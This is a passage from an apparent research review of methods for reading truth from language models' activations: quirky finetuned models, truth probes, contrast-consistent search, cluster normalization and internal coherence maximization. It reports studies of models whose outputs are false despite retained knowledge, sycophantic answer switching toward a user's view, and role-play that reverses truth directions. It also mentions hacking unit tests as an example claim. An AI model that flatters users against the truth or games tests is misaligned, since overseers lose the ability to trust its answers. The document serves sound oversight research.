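The most important cases for supervision are those where a model's output is wrong even though the model has the information to do better. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, deliberately created such cases by finetuning eight open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt should accept a result only if its first digit is one too high.

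The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so training alone doesn't determine which of the two a probe will learn. The two answers differ only when Bob's name appears. Similarly, the two kinds of reporter agree whenever people can see what happened to the diamond.

In the middle layers, probes usually tracked the truth even when the model's output was false, but in later layers they sometimes predicted the output instead. The best kind of probe, which used activations recorded with each of the two possible answers filled in, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between Bob's wrong answers and Alice's correct ones.

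In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and used on Bob's hardest. A probe trained on Bob's own labels scored 0.53, which was the floor, and a probe trained on correct labels for Alice scored 0.87, which was the ceiling. The best method averaged 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between them. That share varied by task and was only 40% on the science quiz, which Burns and colleagues also used.

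Mallen and colleagues choose which layer to probe without using any labels for Bob. They take the earliest layer where the probe gets at least 95% of its best above-chance score on familiar questions. This avoids the late layers, where a probe might be just as accurate in training but learn the model's output rather than the truth. They also found that some probes with random weights did reasonably well once labeled examples were used to determine which end meant "true". A good score therefore doesn't mean the probe has found the only direction related to truth, or the one the model uses.

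These experiments are the best evidence here that a model can retain knowledge while giving false outputs. But finetuning had trained every model on the correct answers in Alice's prompts, which probably made those answers easier to find than they would be in a model that had learned only from a flawed supervisor. Bob's mistakes also followed simple rules tied to a single name. A model that learned human misconceptions throughout pretraining might not separate them as clearly from what it knows.

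### Negation, difficulty and wording

Critics had already found that some truth probes failed on statements containing "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that this failure depends more on the model being probed than on the type of probe, and compares increasingly capable Llama models. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary of the results, probes carried over well to simple logical changes such as negation but less well to question-answering benchmarks.

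Poulis and colleagues find that the answer also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4 to 10, the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 on negated statements, which means it had them almost exactly backwards, as in the worked example. By the middle layers, it handled both kinds well. Testing only statements without negation would not have revealed the early probes' failure on negated ones.

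How well a probe generalizes also depends on the task. One test used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on these statements. A probe trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82, so the model's activations contained the information, but in a form the first probe couldn't use. Probes trained on arithmetic problems with two operations also did poorly on problems with three, scoring below 0.65. In that case the model may not have worked out the answers, because under one prompt even a probe trained on the harder problems scored only 0.59.

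This decline is a problem for easy-to-hard generalization because it occurred even though the added steps were small and all the counting statements used the same kind of facts about cities. The study covers only models with two to nine billion parameters, and the harder statements were also longer, which could explain some of the decline.

The truth direction also changes with the phrasing of the prompt. For simple facts, the direction for a bare statement was almost at right angles to the one for a prompt that first asked whether the statement was correct. Asking did help some probes transfer, such as those trained on arithmetic and tested on facts. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) reports that superficial changes in how a statement is presented made truth representations less reliable across several probing methods, model families and datasets, even for models that usually answered the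 questions correctly.

### When the user wants a different answer

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, so probes evidently still generalize in a larger model and across a wider range of topics.

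The same probes almost completely failed on sycophancy, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To create these cases, the researchers first asked the model a science or mathematics question. Then they asked it again with a biography that presented the user as an expert who favored a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new response as a sycophantic lie. The probes could barely distinguish those responses from ones where the model had kept its original answer. (Some of these "lies" may have been honest changes of mind, since an expert's opinion is evidence.)

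This is probably the most worrying failure for weak-to-strong training, because a supervisor needs a truth probe most when the truth differs from what a person believes, and the probe gave almost no help in that situation. The researchers also found that chat training may contribute to the problem. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the pretrained model and 0.62 after chat training.

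A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one, including sycophancy. Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions that range from ones that work almost everywhere to ones that work for only one kind of statement. A probe trained on a single kind of statement can learn a mixture of these directions. So when a probe fails to transfer, there may still be a more general direction that the training data wasn't enough to identify.

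### Directions that reverse during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used yes-or-no questions to find a "factuality" direction in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers, false answers scored as more factual than true ones on that direction.

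This could mean that the probe had only learned which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore trained a new probe to identify the factual answer both with and without opposite-day prompts. They then replayed longer conversations to the model, including one in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The new probe's direction kept roughly its old meaning for general science questions but reversed for questions about the subject of the conversation.

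The model's own answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on questions about chakras, but only from 99% to 95% on general factual questions. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Stories clearly presented as fiction had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the pattern fits role-playing better than a change in the model's beliefs.

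Larger models were less stable. The reversals were somewhat weaker with 12 billion parameters, and there was little change with 4 billion. Marks and Tegmark found the opposite trend across topics, with larger models giving more reliable directions. The reversals also differ from the results for the quirky models, whose middle layers usually kept the truth readable while the output was false. There were few conversations, and the questions had to be written separately for each, so it is unknown how often reversals happen in ordinary use. But the chakra result shows that a direction can hold under one kind of false answer and still reverse under another.

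### Relying on a single direction

Suppose a supervisor trains a truth probe on questions that people can check, then uses it to judge a stronger model's answers to questions they can't. For this to work, the probe's direction has to keep tracking truth when the questions become harder, the user has a strong opinion, or the conversation becomes long and strange. The recent experiments found failures in each of these cases. Testing the probe on general questions during use wouldn't necessarily reveal such a failure, because in the chakra conversation the probe's results on general questions barely changed while its results on the relevant questions reversed.

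Training on more varied data worked as a remedy for Ying and colleagues, who had correct labels for every kind of case, including sycophancy. They could predict almost perfectly how well a probe would transfer by comparing its direction with the direction of a probe trained on the new cases, but this comparison also requires labels for those cases. A human supervising a more capable model would lack these labels for the questions that matter most.

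The most general direction may also be the wrong one for controlling a model. When Ying and colleagues pushed activations along directions specific to one kind of truth, the model became more confident in correct answers, but pushing along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. The general direction may therefore be easy to read from the activations but contribute little to the model's answer.

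Finetuning a student on weak labels can change how the whole model processes a question, so it doesn't depend on one fixed direction as a probe does. Probe failures are therefore not direct evidence that weak-to-strong training will fail, but they do make it harder to treat "the intended concept" as a single thing in the model that labels can pick out. Training on labels from easy questions could teach the student a narrower concept of truth that agrees with the general one on those questions.

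Probes can also be useful even if no direction always means the same thing. Mallen and colleagues recorded probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged prompts whose scores formed an unusual pattern. With the best probes, this method distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without any labeled examples of Bob's behavior. A supervisor can use it to notice when the model is handling a question in an unfamiliar way, but someone still has to find out which answer is right.

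## Searching a model's activations for truth without labels

Most of the probes described so far learned from correctly labeled examples. If researchers could find truth in a model's activations without any labels, they would need weak labels only to tell which end of a direction means "true", as in the first step of the Claude agents' method that scored 0.93.

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, *contrast-consistent search* (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. (Collin Burns also led OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments a year later.) To avoid relying on fallible human judgments, the team looked for a property that distinguishes truth from most other things a model represents. They chose consistency under negation, which means that the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no.

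### How the search works

CCS starts with unlabeled yes-or-no questions. Researchers turn each question into a *contrast pair*, two texts that differ only in the answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". They run the model on both texts and record the activations for the last token.

The activations of the two texts should differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the final word, the researchers subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. If half the "Yes" texts are true, truth and falsehood cancel in the average, so subtracting it preserves the difference between true and false texts.

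They then train a linear probe, p, that gives each text a probability of being true. The probe has no labels to match. Training instead reduces a loss with two terms for each pair:

Consistency: [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

Confidence: [min(p(yes), p(no))]²

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text about cats a probability of 0.8 and the "No" text 0.3. The consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)², or 0.01, because the two probabilities add up to 1.1 instead of 1. The confidence term is 0.3², or 0.09, so the pair's total loss is 0.10. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 would reduce it to 0.0025.

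The loss needs both terms. With only the consistency term, a probe could reach a loss of zero by giving every text 0.5, which the confidence term penalizes by 0.25 per pair. A probe trained only on the confidence term could do the same by giving every text 0, which the consistency term penalizes by 1 per pair.

To answer a question, the researchers average p(yes) and 1 − p(no). For the first pair of probabilities this gives (0.8 + 0.7)/2, or 0.75, so the answer is yes. But the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", since probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 have the same loss as 0.95 and 0.05. In their tests, Burns, Ye and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate, which requires knowing the correct answers. They also describe a way to choose without those answers, by joining two statements that the probe puts on opposite sides with "and". One of the two must be false,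 so the joined statement is false, and the side where the probe puts it is the false side.

### Accuracy without labels

The team tested CCS on six language models (RoBERTa, DeBERTa, GPT-J, T5, UnifiedQA and T0) and ten datasets, covering subjects such as sentiment, news topics and common sense. They compared it with *zero-shot* prompting, which gives the model a question without examples and takes the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. They also strengthened this baseline by shifting the threshold so that each answer came out half the time. The averages leave out T0 because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

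CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the strengthened baseline and 62.8% for ordinary prompting. It gained most on T5, where accuracy rose from 58.8% to 71.5%, and did slightly worse than prompting on RoBERTa. Its accuracy also varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt.

Even in the study most favorable to CCS, a probe trained on the same activations with correct labels was more accurate, averaging 83.7% to CCS's 71.2%. Since guessing gets 50%, CCS achieved about 63% of the labeled probe's gain over chance (21.2 points out of 33.7).

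Other results suggest that the direction was easy to find. A probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across datasets, and CCS sometimes did well with a single contrast pair. CCS also did more than repeat the model's output. In one test, the answer was in the middle of the prompt, where DeBERTa's final output should reveal little about it. CCS still classified 93.7% of Amazon reviews correctly, compared with 71.6% for a method that used the output.

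In the test most relevant to supervision, the researchers tried to make the models answer wrongly by beginning each prompt with absurd answers to other questions, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. For each of the other five models, prompted accuracy fell by less than three points or rose. A list of correct answers affected the models in much the same way as the absurd ones, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the prompt was unusual rather than because it was imitating falsehoods. The result also depended on which part of UnifiedQA the activations came from. The 83.8% came from the encoder, which reads the input. With activations from the decoder, which writes the output, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Mallen and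 colleagues later found something similar in their quirky models, where the truth was easier to recover before the last layers.

### What people still have to supply

The original experiments all used datasets with equal numbers of the two answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that the method can fail when the numbers are unequal, and argues that it may therefore not be truly unsupervised.

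The subtraction step may be partly responsible. Suppose being true adds 1 to some activation and being false subtracts 1. If 90% of the "Yes" texts are true, their average is 0.8. After subtraction, the true texts are at 0.2 and the false ones at −1.8, so nine out of ten texts have lost most of the signal. A researcher can avoid this by balancing the dataset, but that requires knowing something about the answers.

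Researchers also choose the questions and the two answers to contrast. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that even CCS needs datasets with clear positive and negative cases. For a set of movie reviews, ending one text in "positive" and the other in "negative" already considerably narrows the range of concepts the search might find. On the salience account, labels mainly serve to indicate which concept is intended, and here the dataset's design does much of that instead.

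### The loss adds little to the contrast pairs

Burns, Ye and colleagues also tried methods that don't use the rules of probability. For each pair, they subtracted the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations, then found the direction along which these differences varied most (the *top principal component*). Classifying questions by which side of zero they fell on along this direction gave 70.1% accuracy. Searching instead for a direction that split the differences into two tight groups gave 70.2%. The consistency and confidence terms therefore added only about one percentage point to the accuracy that the contrast pairs gave without them.

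Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, show why the methods are so similar. Let X and Y be the positions of a pair's "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Both average zero after the subtraction step, so the variance of their difference is:

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY]

Here E means the average over all pairs. The first two terms are large when X and Y are both far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term increases the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance between the two texts therefore tends to have a low CCS loss.

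CCS mostly finds whatever differs most prominently between the two texts of a pair, which is close to what Marks and Tegmark mean by a salient feature. The good results show that truth, or something correlated with it, was often that feature in these datasets, but they leave open whether the loss can identify truth when something else is more prominent.

### Any yes-or-no property can satisfy the loss

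Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach a perfect loss without tracking truth. For example, a probe could assign 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when a question has more than ten words, and do the reverse otherwise. The two numbers always add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. The smaller number is always 0, so the confidence term is zero too. The probe's answers depend only on the question's length, and the same proof works for any other yes-or-no property of the question.

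The same construction works for any list of answers, including a random one. A set of 1,000 questions has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of yes-or-no answers, and each has a probe with a perfect loss.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Subtracting the earlier example's probabilities, 0.8 and 0.3, from 1 gives 0.2 and 0.7. This changes the answer from yes to no, but the consistency term is still 0.01. The original confidence term falls from 0.09 to 0.04 because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a quirk of the formula and correct it by using the distance to the nearest extreme, whether 0 or 1. The confidence term is then 0.04 before and after the change. A probe's answers could therefore be reversed on any chosen questions, to match any list of answers, without changing the corrected loss.

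These theorems prove that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can represent them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that the outcome depends on which features the model, prompt and training procedure favor. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about perfect feedback similarly leaves open the choice between honesty and simulation.

### Random words and Alice's opinion

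To see what CCS training finds in practice, the team made small changes to the prompts. Their main model was the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, and in each experiment they trained 50 probes from different random starting points. The task was to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. In one version, they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest.

With ordinary prompts, the probes classified the reviews well. Adding "Banana" or "Shed" to the prompts reduced their accuracy on the reviews to 50%, the same as guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead perfectly separated the prompts with "Banana" from those with "Shed". The top principal component also tracked the added word.

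A linear probe can do this even though both texts in a pair end in the same added word. Laurito and colleagues suggest this is because models also represent combinations of features. Suppose some activation is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 for the other two combinations. Then the "positive" text scores 1 and the "negative" text −1 for every "Banana" review, and the signs are reversed for every "Shed" review. The two texts of a pair always have opposite scores, as the loss requires, and the "positive" text's score shows which word the researchers added. Subtracting the average of all the "positive" texts doesn't remove this pattern, because that average is zero.

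A more realistic version of the experiment used an opinion instead of a random word. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with and gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Stating her opinion once was enough to produce this result in Chinchilla and T5. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was more resistant, and the team stated her opinion five times to get a similar result.

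This looks like the human simulator, because the search found what a person in the text believed rather than what was true. But Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may have learned something simpler, such as whether the two labels in the prompt, each "positive" or "negative", matched.

In another experiment, the prompt only implied an opinion. The task was to identify the topics of short texts, and worked examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of Chinchilla's CCS probes gave her wrong answer for new texts about companies but did well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly stayed accurate.

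Even natural changes to a prompt affected the results. Chinchilla's probes did poorly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, until the researchers added an instruction to read each question literally and avoid myths. Laurito and colleagues repeated this with Mistral-7B on a similar dataset. The instruction raised CCS accuracy from 66% to 73%, and attributing the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised it to 76%. A probe trained with correct labels got 81% under all three prompts.

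The truth was therefore about equally readable each time, but the prompt changed how prominent it was. The added words had a similar effect on Mistral-7B, where CCS fell to 53% on the movie reviews although a labeled probe still got 94%. Linear readability and prominence are two possible meanings of "salient", and the truth can be linearly readable without being prominent at all. Only a search without labels depends on the truth being prominent.

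### Removing distractions by clustering

Laurito and colleagues propose a remedy called *cluster normalization*. They first average the two activation lists in each contrast pair. One text is true and the other false, so truth should cancel out of the average, while anything the two texts share remains. They then group pairs with similar averages, using an algorithm that doesn't need the number of groups set in advance, and do the subtraction step separately within each group.

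In the "Banana" example, the algorithm should put the "Banana" reviews in one group and the "Shed" reviews in another. Every "positive" text in the "Banana" group scores 1 on the distracting activation, so the average is also 1 and subtracting it leaves zero. The difference between true and false texts remains after the subtraction because the group's "positive" texts include both.

With this change, Mistral-7B's CCS accuracy on the reviews rose from 53% to 77%, and the top principal component's accuracy rose from 51% to 81%. With Alice's stated opinion in the prompt, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but the principal component only went from 68% to 69%. The researchers used the grouping only to train the probes and tested them with ordinary normalization, so the gains don't depend on knowing a new question's group. They found similar improvements with added random words across six models.

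Their work also suggests that some of the original failures were less general than they appeared. Alice's explicit opinion distracted probes less than in the earlier experiments. For Mistral-7B, most CCS probes fell to chance on sentiment, but only a few had learned her opinion. The team also repeated the experiment about companies and couldn't reproduce the failure on any of the three models they tried, even with the ordinary method.

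Clustering made almost no difference to the experiment with Professor Smith, however, and Laurito and colleagues say that it doesn't separate a model's own knowledge from the knowledge of someone it is simulating. This is probably because a feature for what people believe has the same structure as truth, since people would accept one text in each pair and reject the other. Like truth, it should therefore cancel out of the pair's average and remain after the subtraction. Cluster normalization can remove a word like "Banana" that both texts share, but it has no obvious way to remove human opinion.

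### Adding more consistency rules

Truth obeys many rules besides negation. A statement and its paraphrase should get the same answer, and "A and B" can't be more probable than A. Burns, Ye and colleagues suggested adding such rules to the search. VINC-S, a 2024 method from EleutherAI, requires consistency across paraphrases.

Farquhar and colleagues expect extra rules to eliminate distractions as crude as "Banana", but not the simulated beliefs of other people. Someone who believes in astrology will usually give the same answer when the question is rephrased, and will reject the opposite answer. Real people contradict themselves, so enough rules might expose an exact simulation of a person, but a model could still represent a more consistent version of that person's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues had a similar worry about consistency checks on reporters.

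In a post accompanying their paper, Farquhar and colleagues put the chance that unsupervised methods based on consistency won't be directly helpful at 70%, and they were more confident that CCS itself won't be. Researchers have continued to develop CCS. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts the search as an eigenvalue problem, the kind of calculation used to find principal components, and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) adds measures of how robust the results are. A more stable search would be useful, since the original could learn either the review's sentiment or the added word, depending on its random start. But it would still need something to make it select truth over other consistent features.

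Later work supports the use of contrast pairs more than it supports the loss. Mallen and colleagues' best probe for the quirky models also used contrast pairs, but they trained it with labels.

### Choosing truth from a short list

In 2022, Burns set out a more modest hope, that a model might have only a few features that behave like truth, such as what is true and what a human would say is true. Researchers could repeatedly search for a direction unrelated to the ones they had already found, then work out which one represented the model's own view. If they found eight candidates, choosing among them would take three bits of information, which weak labels could easily supply. The labels would then only be selecting a concept the model already had, as the salience account proposes.

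But the choice is harder than the number of bits suggests because, as with Christiano and colleagues' two reporters, human labels can't easily separate what is true from what a human would say. Researchers would need questions that people usually get wrong but whose answers the researchers know, such as questions about common misconceptions. Even then, the entry they choose could represent what a well-informed person would say rather than what is true.

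Farquhar and colleagues also doubt that the list would be short. Representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and each of these could pass the same consistency tests. The evidence so far supports them, though it doesn't settle how long the list is. Farquhar and colleagues report that Fabien Roger, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (2023), constructed several different probes that all had low CCS loss and high accuracy. Ying and colleagues, working later with labeled data, also found a range of truth directions, from general to specific.

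Some of these probes may measure the same feature in slightly different ways, which could keep the list manageable. Labels on easy questions might then be enough to choose between candidates found on hard ones. Researchers at Anthropic tested this possibility in 2026.

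## Having a model label its own data, and where that fails

That test came out of a newer line of work in which a model labels a dataset itself. If labels only point at a concept the model already has, perhaps the model can work out from the task alone which concept people mean, without anyone labeling data. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, using an algorithm called *internal coherence maximization* (ICM). The team, mostly at Anthropic and including Collin Burns and Jan Leike, describes the approach as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervisor.

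### Scoring a set of labels

ICM looks for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. Each item in the dataset is a claim, such as a proposed answer to a question, followed by "I think this claim is", and the model completes it with "True" or "False". To score one label, the researchers put all the other claims and their labels in the prompt and record the probability the model gives to that label. The sum of the logarithms is the set's *mutual predictability*:

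P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labeled claims)

Here D is the labeled dataset, xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ is its label. The sum is high if the labels all follow one rule that the model can pick up from examples. But "everything is true" is also such a rule, so the full score subtracts contradictions:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts the pairs of labels that can't both be right, and α, usually 50, sets the balance. For example, two different answers to a math problem can't both be correct, and reply A can't be both better and worse than reply B.

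Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are short programs that check whether code works. Claims 1 and 2 contradict each other, and so do 3 and 4, so only four of the sixteen possible labelings are consistent. This table compares three of those four with the labeling that marks everything true. The probabilities are made up.

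| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Rule they follow | Probability of each label, given the others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | The usual meaning of "harmless" | 0.90 | −21 |
| True, False, True, False | The reverse | 0.70 | −71 |
| False, True, True, False | None | 0.40 | −183 |
| True, True, True, True | Everything is true | 0.95 | −14 |

The usual meaning prevails over its reverse because the claims contain the word "harmless", whose meaning the model has learned. Nothing comparable in CCS indicated which end of its direction meant "true".

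With these numbers, however, marking everything true gets the best score, because the two contradictions it creates subtract only two points each. Wen and colleagues similarly found that maximizing the score left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly.

### The search

A realistic dataset has far too many possible labelings to score them all. ICM builds one up in steps:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, usually eight.
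2. It picks another claim, which may or may not have a label yet. Unlabeled claims with a logical connection to labeled ones are much more likely to come up.
3. It gives this claim whichever label the model finds more probable after reading the labeled claims.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries every consistent pair of labels for the two claims and keeps the pair with the highest score. A correct label can therefore overturn an earlier wrong one.
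5. It keeps the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by d, it keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), then returns to step 2.

T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. At step n it is 10/(1 + 0.99 ln n), with a minimum of 0.01. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5 at the first step, but about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search recover from a poor start. In one test with all the starting labels wrong, the final accuracy dropped only moderately.

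The search averages two to four steps per claim. The researchers then finetune the pretrained model on the final labels or use the labels as examples in a prompt.

### Accuracy compared with real labels

The team used Llama 3.1 models without chat training. The models judged solutions to grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and answers to questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They also judged which of two replies to a user was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The table gives test accuracy after finetuning on labels from different sources.

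| Task | Model size | Correct labels | Crowdworkers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 billion | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 70 billion | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 70 billion | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |

On the first two tasks, the model's own labels were only about a point worse than correct ones. On Alpaca, they beat human labels. Each human label came from one person, while a vote among four people decided the test answers. CCS probes reached only 67%, 63% and 53% on the three tasks, even though the researchers reported the best layer and direction for each task.

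The TruthfulQA result is probably inflated. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, point out that the consistency rule for this dataset used the correct labels. It required answers to the same question to share a label whenever they were all true or all false. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that doesn't host its national government, and the proposed answers include London, Rome and Moscow, which are all false. If the model confidently labels one of these false, the rule leads it to label the others correctly without having to judge them separately.

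ICM's remaining errors also did less harm than random ones. When Wen and colleagues made equally accurate labels with random errors, prompts containing those labels worked substantially worse. Random errors were the easiest kind to overcome in OpenAI's experiments, but the students there trained on thousands of examples, enough for such errors to average out. A prompt holds far fewer examples (160 for Alpaca), so each error makes it noticeably harder to tell what rule the labels follow. ICM's errors come from the model itself, so they probably fit the concept it would have used anyway.

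Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, found the same thing with opinion surveys. They asked a model to predict the most common answer in a given country, with examples of that country's answers in the prompt. The model was 71.7% accurate with examples labeled by ICM and 71.2% accurate with the real survey answers. With labels that were as accurate as ICM's but scrambled to fit together less well, the model's accuracy fell by about eight points and was no better than with no examples. So when labels only have to indicate a concept, both their accuracy and whether they fit a single concept matter.

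In their most ambitious test, Wen and colleagues had the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies. The conversations were too long to fit in one prompt, so they used a variant of ICM that finetunes the model on most of the labels and has it relabel the rest. They trained a reward model on the resulting labels, then used it to train a chat assistant through reinforcement learning. A separate reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored this assistant about as highly, on average, as an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. The self-labeled version did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding.

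Human labels still had an advantage over Claude's own labels when the team tested the reward models themselves on two difficult test sets, one of chat and one of mathematics. Most of the reward models were close to guessing, but the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

### Prompting the model with its own answers

Shrivastava and colleagues, whose team included one of ICM's co-authors, tested parts of the algorithm separately to see which mattered. The most useful were the consistency rules and *bootstrapping*, which here means using a model's answers from one round as examples in the next. (OpenAI's bootstrapping instead passed labels up through larger and larger models.) Their simplest version has three steps:

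1. Ask the model to label a batch of claims without any examples.
2. Put eight of those claims in a prompt with the model's own labels, half of them True and half False, and have it label a new batch.
3. Put 128 claims from the new batch in a prompt, again with the model's labels, and use it to answer the test questions.

With consistency rules applied after each round, bootstrapping recovered 83–100% of the gap between prompting without examples and prompting with many correct labels. A version with finetuning recovered 91–99% of the corresponding gap. Bootstrapping also needed much less compute than ICM. Each ICM step recalculates the probability of every label so far, so the total compute grows with the square of the dataset's size. With the 70-billion-parameter model, ICM took hours on four high-end processors to label 256 examples, while bootstrapping labeled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

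The team also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labeled all 256 examples. A supervisor without correct labels couldn't have known when to stop. The original researchers confirmed that the settings were correct, and others reported similar problems.

Most surprisingly, a few examples labeled True or False at random recovered 53–93% of the gap. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example brought the model within a point of its result with correct labels. Random labels can't indicate a concept, so the claims themselves must have indicated it, perhaps along with the format of the examples. This is strong evidence that these tasks are very salient to the model, but it also makes them poor tests of whether labels can pick out a concept. Labels mattered more on GSM8K, where accuracy was about 61% with random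 labels and 68% with correct ones.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They treat a set of answers as coherent if the pretrained model assigns the whole set a high probability, and prove that searching for coherence amounts to preferring answers that are simple to describe given what the model learned in pretraining. In their theory, the supervision is "already embedded in the pretrained prior", so the methods should succeed when that prior is close to the truth and fail when it isn't.

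### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make ICM fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and they counted that poem as better. They told the 70-billion-parameter Llama model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

They conclude that the method can't bring out a concept unless it is "salient" to the model. But Llama can surely tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", and it would probably have done well if they had asked it to pick the poem that mentions the sun. It didn't know that the people setting the task preferred such poems, and it couldn't have learned this from the instructions or from its own ideas about good poetry. It would have learned this from labels, even if many of them had been wrong.

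Qiu and colleagues' theory gives a rough idea of how many labels this takes. It considers every possible rule for answering and picks the one with the highest accuracy on N labeled examples after subtracting a penalty:

penalty = √[(2b + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

Here b is the number of bits needed to describe the rule's answers using the pretrained model, so less probable answers take more bits, and δ is the chance that the theory's guarantee fails. The penalty shrinks as labels accumulate, so the labels gradually outweigh the pretrained model's probabilities.

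Suppose that "choose the better poem" takes 100 bits to specify and "choose the poem with the sun" takes 400, with δ at 0.05. If the labels are all correct, the sun rule matches every one and the quality rule matches half, so the sun rule wins after about 400 labels. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the sun rule matches 75% and needs about 1,600 labels to win.

A third rule that also reproduces the supervisor's mistakes would match every label but take 1,000 bits to describe. It overtakes the sun rule at about 2,150 labels. In this example, the supervisor can teach an unexpected preference without teaching her mistakes only if she provides between about 1,600 and 2,150 labels. If her mistakes are easier to describe, as common human misconceptions probably are, the range narrows or disappears. The formula comes from a worst-case guarantee and doesn't describe how finetuning behaves, but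 it shows why teaching a concept the model doesn't expect is riskier than pointing to one it already favors. Pointing needs few labels, while teaching may need so many that the model learns the supervisor's errors too.

Sometimes a few labels are enough to correct the search. In the survey experiments, ICM did worst on Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain. Mahbub and colleagues gave it four real answers for each country, on the questions where the model was least certain, and ran the search again. Accuracy on Nigeria rose by more than 30 points to 70%, compared with 42% when the four questions were chosen at random. Four labels can't describe a country's opinions, so they must mostly have moved the search toward a set of opinions the model already associated with some population. The gain may overstate the labels' effect, because the researchers chose the three worst results, which would tend to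 improve on a second run anyway, and the other countries showed no significant change.

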